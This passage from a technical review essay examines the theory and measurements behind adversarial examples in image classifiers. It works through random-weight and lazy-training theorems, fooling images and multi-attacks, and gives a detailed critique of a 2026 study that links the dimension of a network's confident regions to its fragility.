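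For a ReLU network, the attack starts with a target input and gradually changes the original until its class scores match the target's. On each linear piece, matching ten class scores requires solving ten linear equations, so about ten adjustable coordinates are normally enough. The attack uses the same coordinates on every piece, so it changes only about ten in total. On MNIST, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways could make the network classify a digit it had confidently recognized as any other digit.

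The weakness of the few-coordinate argument is that it can require large changes. Daniely and Schacham consider a linear classifier with a score of at least 1, inputs between −1 and 1, and no weight larger than 1/√n. An attacker who changes only one coordinate must change it by at least √n to bring the score to zero. For n = 784 this is 28, or fourteen times the width of the allowed range. The argument therefore doesn't show that errors are close in L2 or L-infinity distance, or that the altered input is a possible image.

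### From random to trained weights

An untrained network's labels are unrelated to the true classes, so with two equally common classes the network is wrong about half the time on average, even without an attack. The theorems show that its label is easy to change, which matters for adversarial examples only if trained networks' labels are similarly easy to change.

The proofs rely on the score being small, which training can change. A random weight vector is almost at right angles to any given input, so most of the terms in the score cancel. Training can align the weights with the differences between the classes, which makes the terms cancel less. For example, Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging images of digits did not make them easier to attack, whereas with random weights the necessary change would have become a smaller fraction of the length of the image vector.

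In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham scaled MNIST digits to a length of 28 and trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of 1000 digits, gradient descent found an input a few units away that the network labeled differently. The random-weight theorems predict a distance of this order of magnitude, but a test at one value of n can't show whether the distance follows the 1/√n rule.

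*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for some trained networks. In lazy training, a very wide network fits its data while each hidden unit's weights barely move from their random starting values. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with m units in which each unit's weight vector moves by at most C/√m, for some constant C. If the inputs have length 1, each unit's contribution to the score then changes by at most C/m, and the whole score by at most C. The gradient's length is still of order √n, so one step of order 1/√n changes the label.

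The theorem holds for every set of weights within the allowed range, whichever training method produced it, including adversarial training. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, at least 90% of the inputs are misclassified or have an adversarial example at a distance of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Unlike the theorems about untrained networks, this one covers classifiers that can be accurate on unaltered data.

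However, the width must be at least n^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(n^0.24). At n = 3072, the lower limit is about 230 million and the upper limit is about 960 times the unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until n reaches about three million. In experiments with networks of ordinary size, Wang and colleagues still saw robust accuracy fall sharply at input changes of order 1/√n. But robust accuracy improved when they let the weights move farther from their starting values, so the result may have little relevance to networks that change a lot during training.

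Montanari and Wu also describe a result by Vardi and colleagues that does not require the weights to stay near their starting values. It shows that two-layer ReLU networks are fragile if training converges to a network that classifies all the training examples correctly. The proof assumes at most √n training examples, which is only 55 for 32×32 colour images.

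## Measurements of how much input space trained networks assign to wrong classes

The theorems about random weights do not establish how a trained network labels the parts of input space that contain no photographs. Researchers have searched those parts directly for static that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" or "truck". If we treat every such label as wrong for static, these are errors. They are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether they are common.

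### Early searches

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to create images that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with high confidence. The algorithm altered images at random and kept the highest-scoring image for each class. Against a network trained on MNIST, it needed fewer than 50 generations to reach 99.99% confidence for every digit. A network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of changes to individual pixels, the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Images built from regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5000 generations.

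These searches show that confident errors exist far from the data, but not that the errors fill much of the input space, because selection over thousands of generations can find very rare images. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the MNIST network with an extra class for the fooling images, but evolution still found new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, asked whether adversarial images are isolated points. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise of varying strength and recorded how often the label changed. The noise had to be much stronger than the perturbations that created the images to move all of them out of their adversarial regions. Many adversarial images therefore lie in fairly wide regions, although the correctly labelled originals were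 more robust to noise.

A single flat boundary would produce much the same result. Suppose an adversarial image lies beyond such a boundary by 1% of the length of the change that created it. Noise as long as that change then carries the image back across the boundary in about 39% of cases for MNIST (n = 784), but in fewer than one case in 10,000 for the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle used (n = 146,523). They did find adversarial images more stable on ImageNet than on MNIST. The experiment is good evidence against tiny pockets, but it samples only points near each image, so it can't measure what share of the cube is assigned to wrong classes.

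One of the three classifiers was logistic regression, which is linear. Tabacof and Valle concluded that it seemed no more susceptible to adversarial images than a deep network on the same digits, and they call it more robust in their abstract. The comparison is rough, because the linear classifier misclassified 7.5% of ordinary test digits and the deep network only 0.8%. Still, it does not support the idea that depth causes the susceptibility.

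### Controlled tests of possible causes

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, International Conference on Pattern Recognition, 2020) lists low-probability pockets first among the popular explanations. It mistakenly describes the rational numbers as not dense, and none of its experiments tests for pockets directly.

The closest experiment concerns "bridges", narrow strips of one class that run through regions belonging to other classes. Networks tend to join all the inputs of a class into one connected region, so an outlying training image might force a network to create a bridge to it. Li and colleagues trained ten shallow networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images that all ten always misclassified. A deeper network trained without those images was more accurate under attack, and slightly less accurate on clean images, than one trained on the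 full set. As a control, they also trained a network with the same number of images removed at random.

Hard examples therefore seem to make networks more fragile, but we can't tell from the experiment what shape the resulting errors have. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers also became fragile when they had to fit hard examples, even though a linear classifier has no bridges or pockets. In the test of linearity, stronger penalties on large weights lowered the network's confidence under attack but had no consistent effect on its accuracy. All these experiments used the one-step fast gradient sign method, so a stronger attack might change the comparisons.

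### Counting regions around an image

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, estimated how many separate regions surround an image by looking for a single change that could be added to many images at once and give each one a different, arbitrarily chosen label. Against a network with 1000 ImageNet classes, ordinary gradient descent found such a change for about 160 images of 224 by 224 pixels. The method worked equally well when the starting images were random noise.

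To get a count, Fort supposes that each image has N regions of high confidence around it, arranged independently from one image to the next. With C equally likely classes, a random change that puts m images into such regions gives all of them the intended labels with probability 1/C^m. For at least one of the N regions to give all m images their intended labels, N must be at least about C^m. With C = 1000 and m = 100, C^m is 10³⁰⁰. Fort states the result only as a power of ten with an exponent of order 100.

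The estimate assumes independence and counts patches that may all belong to a few connected regions. The changes were also large compared with the usual limit of 8/255. Most importantly, we can't infer the volume of the regions from their number. For example, the degree-33 polynomial built earlier has about 10³⁶⁹⁹ pockets of error, but they can be made as small as we like.

Multi-attacks show that the network is far from linear over these distances. Suppose we add the same change to two images, and want the first labelled "cat" and the second "dog". In a linear classifier, the change shifts both images' cat scores by the same amount, and likewise their dog scores. It can produce these labels only if the cat score minus the dog score was already higher for the first image than for the second, and then no change can produce the reverse labels. A single change therefore can't give a hundred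 images arbitrary labels in a linear classifier. Fort also found a flat two-dimensional slice of image space on which the network's "turtle" region traces the outline of a tortoise against a background of "daisy". A linear classifier's regions are convex, so they can't form outlines.

### The dimension of a confident region

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, which Fort wrote with Alessandro Salvatore and Surya Ganguli in March 2026, measures dimension instead of counting regions. For a class c, it considers the set of inputs x in the cube for which the network's confidence p(c | x) is above 0.9. The paper calls this set the network's perceptual manifold for c, but "confident region" is plainer, and the set need not be a manifold in the mathematical sense.

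The researchers sample the region by starting from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly changing it in the direction that raises the logarithm of p(c | x) fastest. They reset any value that leaves the range 0 to 1, and stop when the confidence passes 0.9. They then estimate the region's dimension in two ways, using up to a million samples.

The first is the participation ratio. Let λ₁, …, λ_n be the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the samples along n perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

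(λ₁ + … + λ_n)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_n²).

If the samples vary equally in r directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is r. Directions with little variance add little to it.

The second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In a region of dimension q, the second neighbour is more than t times as far away as the first for a fraction t^(−q) of samples, so the two distances are almost equal when q is large. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with q, so the estimate gives only a lower bound on q for regions of high dimension.

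For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack, the participation ratio was about 3060 out of a possible 3072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the photographs in a class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, the figure for a standard network was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

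CLIP, a network that matches images with text, gave similar results. At full resolution, images that strongly matched a description had a participation ratio about nine tenths of the maximum. The ratio was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

The researchers also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies, most of them trained to resist attacks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions on both measures, though these were still about 250 and 150 for the most robust networks. The ascent had to move the noise farther to reach regions of lower dimension. The squared L2 distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest. The researchers plotted both relationships but didn't report correlation coefficients.

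The researchers argue from these results that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a 3060-dimensional region fills nearly all of image space and comes very close to every image. They conclude that networks can't become robust until the dimension of their confident regions is as low as that of human concepts.

### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, the study models a confident region as a solid ellipsoid with q dimensions and a randomly placed centre. The average squared distance from a random point of the cube to the ellipsoid is about

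(n − q)/6 + max(0, √(q/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term comes from directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the point and the centre differ by 1/6 on average, after squaring. The second term treats the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R and measures how far outside it the point lies in the remaining directions.

With half-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 512 for a very low dimension to about 50 when q = n = 3072. The 50 comes from simulation, while the formula gives about 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball, which hides the effect of the short axes.

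A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. The usual limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74, so even a full-dimensional ellipsoid is typically four times as far away as an attack can reach. A distance of 7 is small compared with the 22.6 between two random points, but it is too large to explain why imperceptible changes succeed.

The model also misrepresents volume. The researchers chose the half-axes to give the ellipsoid about the same volume as their ellipsoidal approximation of the standard network's confident region. This ellipsoid has more than 10²⁵⁰ times the volume of the whole cube, yet the real region lies inside the cube. The discrepancy arises because two shapes with the same spread can have very different volumes in high dimension. A ball with the same spread as the cube in each direction has a radius of 16 and more than 10²³⁰ times the cube's volume.

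Most of the ellipsoid lies outside the cube. Concentration of measure implies that if a typical random point is at a distance of about 7 from a set, the set fills less than 10⁻⁶⁰ of the cube. So the model's nearest ellipsoid has an enormous volume but contains almost none of the inputs a network could receive.

### Why dimension does not measure volume

Strictly speaking, every confident region has the full 3072 dimensions, in the most robust network as well as the standard one. The confidence of these networks changes continuously with the input, so if it is above 0.9 at one input, it stays above 0.9 throughout a small ball around that input, and the ball extends in every direction. The lower scores of robust networks therefore reflect the shape and spread of the samples, not the dimension of the region.

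Neither estimate depends on a region's size. Halving a region's width in every direction leaves its participation ratio unchanged, because every variance falls by the same factor, and also preserves the ratios of neighbour distances. But in 3072 dimensions it divides the volume by about 10⁹²⁵. A single face of the cube, such as the set of images whose first value is exactly 1, has no volume but has a participation ratio of 3071, which is higher than the standard network's 3060.

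The thin slabs described earlier, which come close to every image but can have as little volume as we like, have a participation ratio of almost exactly 3072. Thin tubes that wind through the whole cube could have similar properties.

High dimension is also a poor measure of how complicated a classifier is. If a linear classifier labels an image by whether its first value is above 0.5, each label covers half of the cube, with a participation ratio of 3071.4.

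In the standard network, each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has a region of inputs that the network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, and each region has a participation ratio of about 3060. The regions can't overlap, because a network can't be more than 90% confident in two classes at once, so on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube. A high participation ratio therefore doesn't show that a region fills most of the cube.

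A class can have a high dimension without being easy to attack. Li and colleagues created eleven classes of random static that differ only in brightness. In the first, every pixel value is a random number from 0 to 23, in the second from 24 to 47, and so on. Each class varies equally in all directions, so its dimension is as high as possible. Yet a classifier that used only the average brightness would be right almost every time, and changing its answer would require shifting every pixel value by about 12/255. A network trained on these classes was more accurate under the one-step attack than the same kind of network trained on photographs.

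### How the starting images affect the result

The high scores of standard networks may largely reflect the noise from which the ascent starts. N samples of uniform noise in n dimensions have an expected participation ratio of about n/(1 + n/N), because chance differences between the samples make some directions look more variable than others. With a million samples, this is about 3063 for n = 3072, where the network scored 3060, and about 130,800 for images of ImageNet size, where the standard network scored just over 130,000. By a rough calculation, the neighbour method would give about 470 for a million noise images in 3072 dimensions, not far from the 500 that the study reports.

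We should expect this if the ascent moves the noise only a little. The study describes the samples from standard networks as effectively white noise. Their spread comes from the starting images, and the score would be about the same for any classifier whose confident region lies close to white noise.

A simple case shows how the participation ratio depends on distance. Suppose the ascent adds a random change to each noise image, and the changes vary equally in only 20 directions. If their average squared length is 1, the participation ratio is still about 3065. If it is 300, the ratio falls to about 68, because the changes now contribute more variance than the noise. The reported relationship between dimension and distance therefore follows partly from the method.

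An unreviewed blog post from August 2026 reported a direct test of this. Ascents from images that were each a single colour gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a neighbour estimate of about 13. If the colours are random, the starting images vary only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so their participation ratio is also 3. The result is informal and needs checking, but it fits the explanation that short ascents reproduce the dimension of their starting images. It doesn't mean that the confident region has three dimensions, and the post doesn't claim that it does.

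In the same post, the author objected to the comparison with people. The study estimates the dimension of human concepts from a collection of photographs, but people would also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise, or in one surrounded by static. The author reported that adding such images raised both estimates for human concepts to roughly 250, about the participation ratio of the most robust networks. The gap between networks and people therefore depends heavily on which images we count. The author still guessed that the networks' confident regions have a large volume.

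### What the correlations still show

The results for the 18 networks are still useful as measurements of distance. A small change to static is enough to make a standard network classify it confidently as a truck, while networks with high robust accuracy require a much larger change. This resistance is interesting because attackers and defenders had concentrated on changes to photographs, not static. The researchers also ran the ascent for the truck class from photographs of other things. The distances were slightly shorter than from static, and networks that required large changes to static also required large changes to photographs.

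For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ascent produced some recognisable samples for the classes horse (participation ratio 140), dog (133) and deer (80). But the main directions of variation in the samples hardly matched those of real photographs, even for the most robust networks.

Low dimension doesn't seem to be necessary for useful robustness. One network in the study had a robust accuracy of 43%, and the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1397 for dogs to 3016 for frogs. A standard network with a robust accuracy of zero had a participation ratio only slightly above 3016.

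The fixed confidence threshold makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. At a threshold of 0.9, a robust network's confident region therefore excludes the typical photograph of the class. Halving all of a network's scores before they are converted to probabilities would lower its confidence without changing its labels or its robust accuracy, and the ascent would have to move farther to reach 0.9. Part of the correlation could come from this difference in confidence. A fairer test would choose a separate threshold for each network, such as its median confidence on correctly labelled photographs.

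Earlier measurements show a trend in the opposite direction. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for confidently classified inputs in random flat slices through n-dimensional image space. If a slice needs d* dimensions before it reliably contains an input that the network assigns to a class with 50% confidence, they estimate the dimension of that class's region as n − d*. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was above 3000 for every class. Across many networks, those with higher-dimensional regions tended to be more resistant to random noise and other common corruptions. Larger training sets and wider networks also raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it.

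The 2026 study does not cite this work. The two trends may be compatible, because a network can resist random noise without resisting aimed changes, and the studies define and sample the regions differently. But together they make it hard to treat high dimension as a general sign of fragility. The slice method doesn't measure volume either. Nearly every line through an input eventually crosses a given flat boundary, so a two-class linear classifier would score n − 1, or 3071.

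If most random points were at a squared distance of 600 from a confident region, concentration of measure would imply that the region fills less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ of the cube. The measured distances don't prove this, because the ascent may miss shorter routes, which makes its distances upper bounds. For standard networks, a short distance is compatible with anything from a region that fills a large share of the cube to a set of thin tubes with almost no volume.

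Classifying random points of the cube and counting how many pass the threshold would measure the volume share directly. A million points would very probably include at least one from any region that fills more than about five millionths of the cube. The ascent already starts from random images of this kind, so the same experiment could supply the estimate with almost no extra computation.
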